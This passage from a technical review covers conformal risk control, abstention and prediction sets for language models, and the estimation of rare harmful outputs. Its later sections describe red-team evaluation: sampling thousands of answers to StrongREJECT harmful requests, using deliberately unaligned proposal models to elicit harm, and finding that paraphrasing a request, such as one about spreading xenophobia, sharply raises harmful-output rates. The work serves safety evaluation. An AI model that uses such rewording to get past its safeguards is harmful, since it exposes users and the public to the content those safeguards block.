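where errₜ is 1 if the last step was a violation and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and a step size γ of 0.02, a violation lowers the level by 0.018 and a success raises it by 0.002, so nine successes offset one violation. The level cannot drift far, because below 0 the system becomes so cautious that it cannot violate, and above 1 it always does. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, use this to show that after T steps the average violation rate is within

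(max{α, 1 − α} + γ) / (Tγ)

of α, whatever the data. In the example that is 0.046 after 1,000 steps and 0.0046 after 10,000. The bound covers only the average, so the violations may all fall in the week after a shift.

Kotte's version adjusts the release threshold directly and counts a withheld answer as a loss of 0. Counting withheld answers this way makes the target easier to meet than it should be. If a system releases half its answers and its average loss over all of them is 0.10, its average loss on the released answers is 0.20. With each of the seven step sizes Kotte tried, the released answers violated the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

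As printed, however, the update moves the threshold the wrong way. It lowers the threshold when the loss is above the target, so the system answers more often, and raises it when the loss is below the target. The abstention rates suggest that the experiments ran this way too. With a step size of 0.01, the system withheld at most 10% of its answers in 8 of the 16 transfers, although the base risk was never below 0.40. The 14 violations are therefore weak evidence against adaptive conformal inference. The same doubt applies to the more favourable result that the updates reduced violations under gradual drift from 15 of 25 configurations to 1.

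### Feedback on withheld answers

Even a correct update depends on learning whether answers were right. If the system gets feedback only on the answers it releases, the operator must release answers to a new kind of question to find out how well the system handles it, and the mistakes count against the target. Kotte uses this to prove that a system can hardly ever release anything if it must keep the observed risk below α at every moment, under any shift. An adversary can wait for the first released answer and make it a complete failure, which puts the observed risk at 1.

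Feedback on withheld answers, from a verifier or human labels, lets the operator assess a threshold on new questions before releasing any answers. For each threshold, Kotte's monitor keeps a running upper bound on the average expected loss of all answers that score above it, released or not. It releases answers only at a threshold whose bound is at most α. This does not stop the adversary in the proof, who could still wait for the first release. The guarantee covers only the average up to the present, so a sudden change just after certification can still do harm.

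The monitor had no violations in the 16 transfers because it released nothing, as would be true of a system that was switched off. The result is useful only because the same rule releases answers elsewhere. With a target of 0.10, it released 65% of one model's JSON answers, without an error. With a target of 0.40, it released 97% of the same model's name-finding answers, at a risk of 0.26. When the monitor releases nothing on a new dataset, the operator learns, before users are exposed to the errors, that no threshold has yet met the target there. The monitor requires a check on every output. If that check is available before release, the operator can use it directly to filter out bad answers, so the monitor makes most sense when verdicts arrive later, for instance from a daily audit.

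Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, developed a similar monitor for specialist models that keep training while in use. In their main example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check, at any time. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one sample size fixed in advance, so an operator who recomputes it daily will sooner or later get a misleadingly good result. Betting tests avoid this because Ville's inequality covers every moment at once. (*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a comparable guarantee for a calibration set that keeps growing, but only for i.i.d. data.)

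Khosravi and Huo ran their method on 480 streams of questions from eight benchmarks. It never violated the target and released about 53% of answers on average. They then arranged questions in 16 adversarial orders. Adaptive conformal inference violated the target in 15 of them. The new method never did, but it released no answers in nine. Khosravi and Huo describe the method as non-refusing, which is true only of the ordinary streams.

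A weaker guarantee is possible with feedback on released answers alone. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. Each rating gives information about many thresholds, because every threshold below the answer's score would have released the same answer. The risk may exceed the target at first, but the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T as long as the system keeps answering, so the result does not conflict with Kotte's proof.

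With GPT-5.4 and a target of 10%, the method kept the risk under control when the questions switched from trivia to Google searches. When the harder search questions made up 80% of a mixed stream, the risk exceeded the target, at 13.8% after 60,000 questions. The risk was between 16% and 21% on search questions and between 5% and 7% on trivia, almost regardless of the mix, so the overall risk met the target only when there was enough trivia to lower the average.

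Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions addresses this directly. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that with a single threshold, a moderate change in the mix of groups led to errors that exceeded the risk budget in up to 47% of trials. They set thresholds by subject and difficulty and divided δ among the groups. On a school science benchmark, two of three models had no violations in 500 trials, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models abstained on every question.

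### Reweighting and recalibrating

An operator who has unlabelled questions from the new domain can reweight the old calibration data, as Zollo and colleagues did for covariate shift. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. When the shift is large, the weights can be very uneven. The effective number of examples is 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ add to 1. If 10 of 1,000 examples carry half the weight, the effective number is about 40.

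Opoku and Banahene tested whether such weights improve on online updates alone. They weighted past prompts by similarity to the current one and relied on recent prompts when nothing similar was available. In one experiment, GPT-2 continued prompts from a toxicity benchmark, and the prompts shifted between more and less toxic groups. The target violation rate was 10%. Just after a shift, the rate was 14.4% with a fixed threshold and 9.5% with online updates, whether the updates used similarity weights or a plain window of recent prompts. Across all their settings, weighting changed the violation rate by at most about half a percentage point compared with unweighted updates at the same average threshold. The long-run bound is the same for any weights, so it can't be used to choose between weighting schemes.

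A system with a risk guarantee can also meet its target by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a minimum answering rate that the system must meet on the new data. The operator needs labelled examples from the old domain to bound the risk and unlabelled ones from the new domain to bound the answering rate. Liu and colleagues prove that if she knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data is enough in general. In 1,024 synthetic settings, their method certified 583 when it had the exact weights and 8 when it had to estimate them, with no violations in either case. When they moved a real system from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news, the method certified no threshold.

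The remaining option is to label examples from the new domain and calibrate again. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, did this for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem. Recalibration reduced the share of problems answered wrongly from 30.3% to 5.8%, within the target of 6.5%. These percentages are of all problems, including those on which the system abstained. After recalibration, the system answered only about 22% of the problems, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong.

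## Coverage guarantees for open-ended text

When a system can only release or withhold its answer, a user with a hard question often gets nothing. Conformal prediction, the older method behind conformal risk control, instead returns a set of possible answers and bounds the probability that the set misses the right one. This is easy when the possible answers are a short list of labels, but no program can check every possible free-text answer. Researchers have therefore had to change either how they build the set or what they count as a right answer.

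### Sets of labels

Suppose a classifier sorts help-desk messages into billing, technical and medical questions, and gives each class a probability. The operator has nine messages whose class she knows and wants sets of classes that contain the right one at least 80% of the time, so α = 0.2. Split conformal prediction, so called because it splits the calibration data from the training data, takes three steps.

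She first gives each of the nine messages a nonconformity score, which is high when the true class fits the classifier's output badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of the true class. Say the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. She then takes as her threshold the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8,

which is 0.70. For a new message, the prediction set contains every class with a score of at most 0.70, meaning a probability of at least 0.30. If the classifier gives billing 0.50, technical 0.35 and medical 0.15, the set is {billing, technical}. If it gives billing 0.90, the set is {billing}.

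If the ten messages are exchangeable and no scores tie, the score of the new message's true class is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The set includes that class whenever its score is among the eight lowest, which has probability 8/10. This holds even if the classifier is poor. However, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, note that coverage alone does not make the sets small. Their size depends on how reliably the score ranks the true label ahead of the false ones.

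The 80% is an average over messages and over calibration sets, and statisticians call it marginal coverage.

### Sets of tokens

A language model's next token also comes from a list, but a very long one. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, on the first token of answers to reading-comprehension questions. Their baseline ranks the tokens by probability and scores the true token by the total probability from the top of the ranking down to it. With 3,000 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90%, the threshold was 0.985, so each set included the most probable tokens until their total probability reached 98.5%. The sets contained the true token 91.2% of the time, but they averaged 847 tokens because the last few per cent of the probability was spread over hundreds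 of tokens.

Kotla and Kotla then removed control symbols, placeholders and all tokens that never received a probability above 1 in 100,000 on a separate sample. This left 55,721 tokens and cut the average set size to 142 tokens. Lowering the temperature to 0.1, which concentrates probability on the top tokens, cut it to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage.

The last figure is less reliable than the first. Kotla and Kotla chose the temperature on the calibration data, although the guarantee assumes a score fixed beforehand. More worryingly, the low temperature without the vocabulary filter gave only 76.4% coverage. Split conformal prediction should reach its target with any fixed score, and choosing among five temperatures could hardly lower coverage by 14 points with 3,000 examples. The calibration may contain an error, such as a threshold computed at a different temperature, which could also affect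 the 4.3 figure.

Even a valid set of tokens guarantees little about the whole answer. For "The capital of France is", the set was "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", and a model that continues with "the" can still name the wrong city. If each of 100 tokens fell in its set 90% of the time, independently, only 0.003% of answers would have every token in its set. Tokens in a text are also not exchangeable. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) cites a version of the guarantee for dependent data, but that version subtracts from the coverage a term that is hard to know or bound.

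### Sampling several answers

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, introduced a way to build sets of whole answers without searching all possible texts. The method draws answers from the model one at a time and adds each to the set unless it is too similar to one already there or the model gave it too low a probability. It stops when a confidence score for the set is high enough, or after 20 draws.

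If each draw were acceptable with a known probability of 0.3, seven draws would be enough for 90% coverage, since 1 − 0.7⁷ = 0.92. In practice the probability is unknown and differs between questions, so Quach and colleagues use *Learn then Test* to set the thresholds for similarity, quality and confidence. This guarantees, with 95% confidence in the calibration, that the set of answers to a new question contains at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − ε.

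In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the method's average miss rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, confidence scores based on the model's own probabilities produced sets that were less than half the size, averaged over the target miss rates, of those produced by a rule that only counted draws.

The targets in these tests could be reached with 20 draws. Suppose an operator draws 20 answers to each of 1,000 calibration questions, and for 300 questions none of the 20 is acceptable. Because she can only select from those answers, no selection rule can cover more than 70% of the questions, however good its scores are. If a new question is exchangeable with these, there is about a 30% chance that none of its 20 answers will be acceptable. Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, had already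 noted such a ceiling for sets chosen from the results of beam search, a procedure that keeps only the most promising partial answers at each step.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, have the operator check this before choosing a target. They define the minimum achievable risk level as the number of calibration questions without an acceptable draw, divided by n + 1, which here is 300/1,001, or 0.2997. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, whose formula adds another 1/(n + 1), so the lowest target their rule can meet is 301/1,001, or 0.3007. With 20 calibration questions instead of 1,000, that extra term would be almost five percentage points.

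Li and colleagues drew 20 answers per question from five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Coverage usually fell short when the target risk was below the minimum level and held when it was above. Drawing more answers lowered the minimum, but by progressively smaller amounts. If a model answers a question acceptably 5% of the time, the chance of getting no acceptable answer is 36% with 20 draws and 0.6% with 100. Extra draws do not help with questions that the model can never answer.

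### Matching answers by meaning

A method that compares strings would record a miss if the model answered "It's Paris" and the reference answer was "Paris", although any reader would treat the two as the same answer. Quach and colleagues accepted a news summary if enough of its words appeared in the same order as in a summary written by a person. Li and colleagues used a model that rates how similar two sentences are, and accepted an answer if it scored at least 0.7 against the reference.

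Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, builds the set itself out of meanings. The model rewrites each question in five ways and answers each version ten times, and a program groups the 50 answers by similarity. The nonconformity score is the share of answers in groups larger than the one that matches the reference. If 30 answers name one city, 15 a second and 5 a third, and the second is right, the score is 30/50 = 0.6. If no group matches, the score is 1. (Azizi also weights the scores by two measures of uncertainty, which made little difference to the size of the sets.)

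If far more than 10% of questions have no match, a target of 90% pushes the threshold so high that the set usually includes every group. Coverage then equals the share of questions with a match, as it did for Qwen3-8B on three sets of factual questions:

| Questions | Share with a matching group | Coverage, target 90% | Average number of groups in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
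| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

A larger model helped only a little. Across Azizi's six datasets, the share of questions with a match rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, and the larger model's share on SimpleQA was still only 36.6%. Both models are small by current standards, and a model that knows more of the answers would have a higher ceiling.

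Azizi also tried adding an "abstain" label to the set whenever a detector predicted that no group would match. If the label counts as correct when no group matches, average coverage rises to 92.4%. The detector added the label for 46% of questions, and about 57% of those had no matching group.

The guarantee is only as good as the matching rule. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that looser definitions of correctness can admit incomplete or misleading answers, which weakens the link between the guarantee and the truth. For example, a similarity model may well group "take 5 mg" with "take 50 mg" because the sentences are nearly identical. Azizi used a language model to recheck the answers the rule rejected, but did not validate all the answers the rule accepted.

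### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that returns a single answer, made vaguer by deleting claims until it is probably true. The justification treats an answer as the set of more specific statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the true statement "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". Deleting a claim enlarges the set, and an answer with no claims is compatible with everything. The method can therefore reach any target by deleting enough claims, much as a system can by abstaining, so it has no ceiling like the one on sampled sets.

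In their experiments, GPT-4 splits its own answer into claims and counts how many of five alternative answers contain each claim. Suppose four claims have counts of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the one with 3 is false. Any safe threshold has to be above 3, so this answer's nonconformity score is 3, and the true claim with a count of 1 has to go as well. With 25 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the threshold is the 21st smallest of these scores. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that does not exceed it. (A little random noise breaks ties.)

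Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers by hand for each of three tasks. On biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 30% to 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the steps raised the share by about 15 percentage points. The results varied between random splits of these small samples, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

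The losses from deletion can be much larger than this. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 2,400 long answers on eight topics, scoring claims by the model's token probabilities. To make 80% of answers free of false claims, the method had to delete between 81% and 90% of Mistral 7B's claims, depending on the topic. It deleted about 82% of the correct claims and left fewer than four claims per answer. The standard is strict because a single surviving error counts as a failure. If an answer had 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, it would have only a 36% chance of being free of errors. The weaker model and the different scores probably explain much of the difference from the GPT-4 results.

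Deletion also works better for biographies, whose claims mostly stand alone, than for proofs, where a step can depend on the one before it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension that graphs the dependencies between claims and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. The extension assumes that someone knows the true dependencies, which may not be the case in practice.

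Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, leave each answer whole and calibrate which answers the system may give. A second model rates each claim in an answer from 0 to 1, assuming the earlier claims are right, and the answer's score is the product of these ratings. The system discards answers that score below a threshold, then chooses at random, in proportion to weight, among the remaining answers and abstaining. Abstaining has a weight of 0.1, and the 20 sampled answers share the other 0.9 equally. If 5 answers remain, their combined weight is 0.225, so the system abstains with probability 0.1/0.325, or 31%. If none remain, it always abstains.

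With Llama 3.3 70B, both the new method and deletion met their factuality targets. On mathematics problems, deletion left a very high share of solutions without a correct final answer once the target reached 60%. The new method's whole answers became more likely to be complete as the target rose, because it tended to abstain on hard problems and leave solutions to easy ones intact. On biographies, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the whole answers above the trimmed ones, but deletion scored higher on average when refusals were counted. Whole answers were also slightly more likely than trimmed ones to contain a false claim.

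### Coverage by topic and by query

Marginal coverage of 80% allows much lower coverage on some topics. When Rubashevskii and colleagues used one threshold for all eight topics, 85.6% of Mistral's trimmed answers about inventions were free of errors, but only 73.3% of those about landmarks were. For Gemma 3 12B, the share ranged from 65.1% for artworks to 87.7% for films.

An operator who knows each query's topic can calibrate each topic separately, as with the group thresholds of Salem and colleagues. Rubashevskii and colleagues need no topic labels. They train a small network to predict from the query's embedding how strict the threshold should be, then divide the claim scores by this prediction before calibrating. For Mistral, this brought all eight topics to between 79.0% and 81.5%. The proof covers only the overall average, so the improvement by topic is an experimental result. *Conditional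 Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) likewise lets the threshold for sampled sets vary with the query.

Coverage for each particular query is called conditional coverage. No method can guarantee it for every distribution and still return useful sets. According to a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if a method guaranteed conditional coverage at level 1 − α for every distribution, and no single query had positive probability, then for every query, each possible answer would be in the set with probability at least 1 − α.

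To see why, take a query about the capital of France and the absurd answer "a teapot". Imagine a second world that differs only in that "a teapot" is the right answer to this query and a few almost identical ones. If those queries are rare enough, calibration data from the two worlds will almost always look alike, so the method will return the same set in both. With a target of 80%, the set must include "a teapot" at least 80% of the time in the second world, and therefore in the first. The same argument works for any other answer, so the average set would have to contain at least 80% of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) states the equivalent result for numerical predictions, which is that the intervals have infinite expected length.

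The theorem does not apply exactly to real queries, because they are strings and the common ones recur. An operator could calibrate separately for a query that arrives a thousand times a day. A long query that nobody has sent before is close to the case in the theorem, so the operator has to settle for average coverage over groups of queries or make assumptions about how similar queries behave.

### What the reader gets

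Mohri and Hashimoto consider sets of answers hard to interpret and act on. In an illustration by Quach and colleagues, a model writes three reports on one chest X-ray, and two of them mention abnormalities that are not there. A doctor who received all three would have to examine the X-ray herself to find the good one. The guarantee is also unsuited to many safety purposes, because it requires only that the set contain at least one acceptable answer. A set with one harmless answer and nineteen dangerous ones would satisfy it, but a safety evaluator usually wants to know that none is dangerous.

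Li and colleagues reply that a user who wants one answer can take the highest-scoring member of the set and treat the rest as alternatives. They merge near-duplicates to shorten the set, and cite research in which prediction sets improved people's decisions. They also consider the set's size a useful measure of the model's uncertainty. The first point is fair, but the guarantee does not apply to the top answer alone, and the alternatives help only someone who can recognise the right one. Set size is at best a useful measure when the target is achievable, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In Azizi's results, where 90% was out of reach, the model was often consistently wrong, and its sets for SimpleQA were slightly smaller than those for TriviaQA even though they missed the right answer more than three times as often.

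Quach and colleagues offer more help with long answers by highlighting the sentences in a set that are probably correct. They calibrate the highlighting so that, with high probability, every highlighted sentence is acceptable. This is closer to what a safety evaluator wants, although "acceptable" again means sufficient overlap with a sentence written by a person.

The argument for trimming answers is that saying something true is better than refusing. Mohri and Hashimoto found that most biographies lost about half of their claims and remained informative, and the judge's preference for trimmed biographies over refusals also supports this argument. Emmenegger and colleagues caution that real users may not share that preference. A trimmed answer can also mislead. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name, and the trimmed answer described only the blues guitarist, so a user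 who meant someone else would get an accurate biography of the wrong man. If an answer about a medicine keeps the dose but loses the warning about alcohol, every remaining claim is true and the answer counts as a success in the calibration.

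## Estimating the probability of a rare harmful output

Answers that could do serious harm need far lower error targets than the 5% or 10% that may suit a system answering factual questions. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, as Liu, Didier and colleagues note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

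An evaluator can begin by estimating the elicitation probability of a single query, which is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour. She can draw each answer independently from the same distribution, so the i.i.d. assumption holds by construction. The difficulty is the number of answers she needs.

### The rule of three

If each output is harmful with probability p, the chance that n outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean outputs, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, so

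p ≤ 3/n, approximately.

If none of n independently sampled outputs is harmful, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 3/n on the probability of a harmful output. Three hundred harmless outputs therefore support a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

Measuring a small probability takes even more samples than bounding it. With n samples and a true probability p, the relative standard error of the observed share is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 harmful outputs. If the probability is one in a million, that means 100 million samples for one query.

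### Ten thousand answers to the same query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a safety test can miss by checking only a single answer. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards), to five models trained to refuse such requests. They compared one greedy answer (temperature 0) with 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A small fine-tuned language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

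| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column of percentages is very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still get at least one flag on about 63% of queries. The judge was evidently more accurate than that on Olmo-3-7B, since 82% of that model's queries had no flags. If false alarms were equally likely on every query, their rate on that model was at most about 2 in 100,000 answers. The rate may have been higher for models that refuse in a different style.

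### Sampling from a less careful model

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples. The evaluator draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often than the target model does. In the work of Angell and colleagues, it is an altered version of the target. She then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the target was to produce it. If p is the target's distribution over answers, q is the proposal's, and h(x) is 1 when answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n answers is

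estimate = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased because q cancels out of the expected value of each term:

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) = Σ p(x) h(x),

where the sums run over all possible answers. The right-hand side is the target's probability of a harmful answer. The only requirement is that the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

Suppose only two answers, A and B, are harmful. The target gives A with probability 0.0009 and B with probability 0.0001, so the true risk is 0.001. A proposal gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2. Each A has a weight of 0.003 and each B a weight of 0.0005, so the expected value of the estimate is 0.3 × 0.003 + 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.001. With 500 samples, the relative standard error is about 6%, compared with about 141% when sampling directly from the target.

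A badly chosen proposal can be worse than none. Suppose it gives B half the time but A only once in 10,000 answers. About 95% of runs with 500 samples contain no A, and their estimate is about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value of 0.001. In most of the others, a single A with a weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 0.018, which is 18 times too high. The estimates average to the true value, but almost no single run comes close to it. A run with no A also looks reliable, because all its harmful answers have the same weight.

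Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If μ is the true probability and r is the proposal's probability of harm, then

variance = (μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large when the proposal seldom produces harmful answers. The χ² in the second term measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different harmful answers, and is zero if the proposal makes all of them more likely by the same factor. In the first example above, the terms are 1 and 0.75. A perfect proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target, and a single sample would be enough, but building such a proposal would require already knowing μ.

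### Mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues use two devices to keep the proposal close to the target. One is mixing, which draws each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities. If the target's share of the blend is α, each token multiplies the weight by at most 1/α. This is a weak guarantee for a whole answer, since with α = 0.5 the limit after 100 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰.

With switching, the proposal generates the first few tokens and the target generates the rest. Both probabilities are the same from the switch onwards, so every later factor is exactly 1. This works well if the opening words largely determine whether the model will comply, but helps less if the harm depends on something later in the answer.

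A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but matches the target less closely. To balance the two, Angell and colleagues tried a grid of settings on a tenth of the queries, chose the one expected to come closest to the perfect proposal, and used the resulting proposal for all the queries.

The resulting estimates generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the researchers tested on two models with 20 innocuous queries for each trait. It requires access to the model's weights, so a company that only rents a model cannot use it.

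The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest harms. The smallest nonzero share that 10,000 samples can show is 1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out queries with no harmful answer in the direct sample. Yet some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low for direct sampling to confirm in practice.

Liu and colleagues obtained much worse results with the method. They ran it five times on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run, and the average estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. Averaging five direct samples of the same size would have given standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. However, the proposal in this test was hardly more harmful than the target, and in two of the three categories it produced harmful answers less often. This suggests that the errors came more from poor tuning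 than from a flaw in the principle, but the results also show that the method does not always achieve the 10- to 20-fold saving.

Liu and colleagues propose weighted ensemble sampling, which draws only from the original model. The method keeps a fixed number of partly written answers. At intervals it copies the promising ones and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so the estimate stays unbiased. On a small story-writing model, where toxic stories had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version of the method needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling. By the same calculation, importance sampling needed 1.6 times as many as direct sampling.

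The evidence for much rarer events comes from simpler behaviours. Yang and colleagues tested their own proposals on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether particular tokens appeared in the text. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. The method used over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including the computation needed to train the proposal. A factor of 16 is a large error for most purposes, but estimates this accurate may be enough to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a million.

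Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly cut off part of an answer, let the model rewrite that part, and accept or reject the result according to a score. They used this method to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them.

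### Why long answers cause trouble

The weight of an answer is a product with one factor for each token, so small mismatches accumulate. Its logarithm is a sum. If every token adds an independent variance of 0.01 to this sum, the log weight of an answer with L tokens has a variance of s² = 0.01L and is approximately normal. The effective sample size, the same measure as for reweighted calibration data, is then about

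n × (mean weight)² / (mean squared weight) = n × e^(−s²).

For 100 tokens, s² is 1 and the effective sample size is e⁻¹, or 37%, of the number of samples drawn. For 1,000 tokens, s² is 10 and the share falls to e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so 1,000 samples would have an effective size of less than one.

In the longer case, the median weight is less than 1% of the mean, and the heaviest 0.08% of answers carry half of the total weight. A run of 1,000 samples may easily contain none of these answers. The evaluator would then see moderate weights and an estimate that is far too low. She cannot rely on the effective sample size to reveal this, because she computes it from the same sample. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own method, and state that the observed weights cannot prove that the proposal covers harmful answers it has not yet produced.

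Switching after 50 tokens would reduce s² to 0.5 and keep 61% of the sample, however long the answer. Angell and colleagues do not report the length of their answers, so it is unclear how far their results extend. They suggest applying the method to models that reason before answering and to conversations with several turns. In both cases, the weight must include every token sampled from the proposal, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning with the same variance per token would leave e⁻¹⁰⁰ of the sample.

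### The same request in other words

Even an exact estimate applies to only one wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the probability of a harmful output for every version. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For a query about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. For Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 0.19.

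These figures are for the worst of 25 versions, and the very low starting values cannot be checked directly. However, a separate test with direct sampling confirms the general pattern. The test sampled 100 answers to each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The rates were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

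An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will treat the request. If users were equally likely to choose each of the 26 versions of the xenophobia query, the worst one alone would bring the average risk for Llama-3.1-8B to at least 0.28/26, or about 1%, although the original wording looked almost perfectly safe. With a fixed number of samples, it is usually better to test many wordings a moderate number of times each than to estimate the risk of one to seven decimal places. Forecasting the risk of untested queries requires further assumptions.

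### When false alarms outnumber harmful answers

All these methods estimate how often the judge flags an answer. For rare harms, this can be very different from how often the model gives a harmful answer. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In a million answers, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 92% of the flagged answers would therefore be harmless, and the flagged rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

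Importance sampling does not remove this error and can make it more erratic. An ordinary refusal is usually less likely under the proposal than under the target, so its weight is above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer in a sample of 500, the estimate rises by at least 1/500, or 20 times the true rate in this example. A few heavily weighted answers often determine the whole estimate, so it makes sense for people to check those first.

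Human labels suggest that false alarms are a serious problem for the judge that Angell and colleagues used. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that this judge had flagged as harmful in the output of four models. By the printed counts, they rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, but the printed percentages are the other way round. The counts fit the paper's statement that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises. If the counts are right, 78% of the flags were false alarms.

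Four other judges then rated a balanced selection of these answers and were right only slightly more often than chance. They may do better on ordinary answers, because one judge had already flagged every answer in the selection as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. But these are the answers that matter when an evaluator searches for rare harm. One attack in the audit drew up to 10,000 answers per query and accumulated false alarms, so a single flag was weak evidence that it had succeeded. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each query before concluding that the model has failed.

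### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, gives the relationship

flagged rate = sensitivity × harm rate + false-positive rate × (1 − harm rate).

Solving for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

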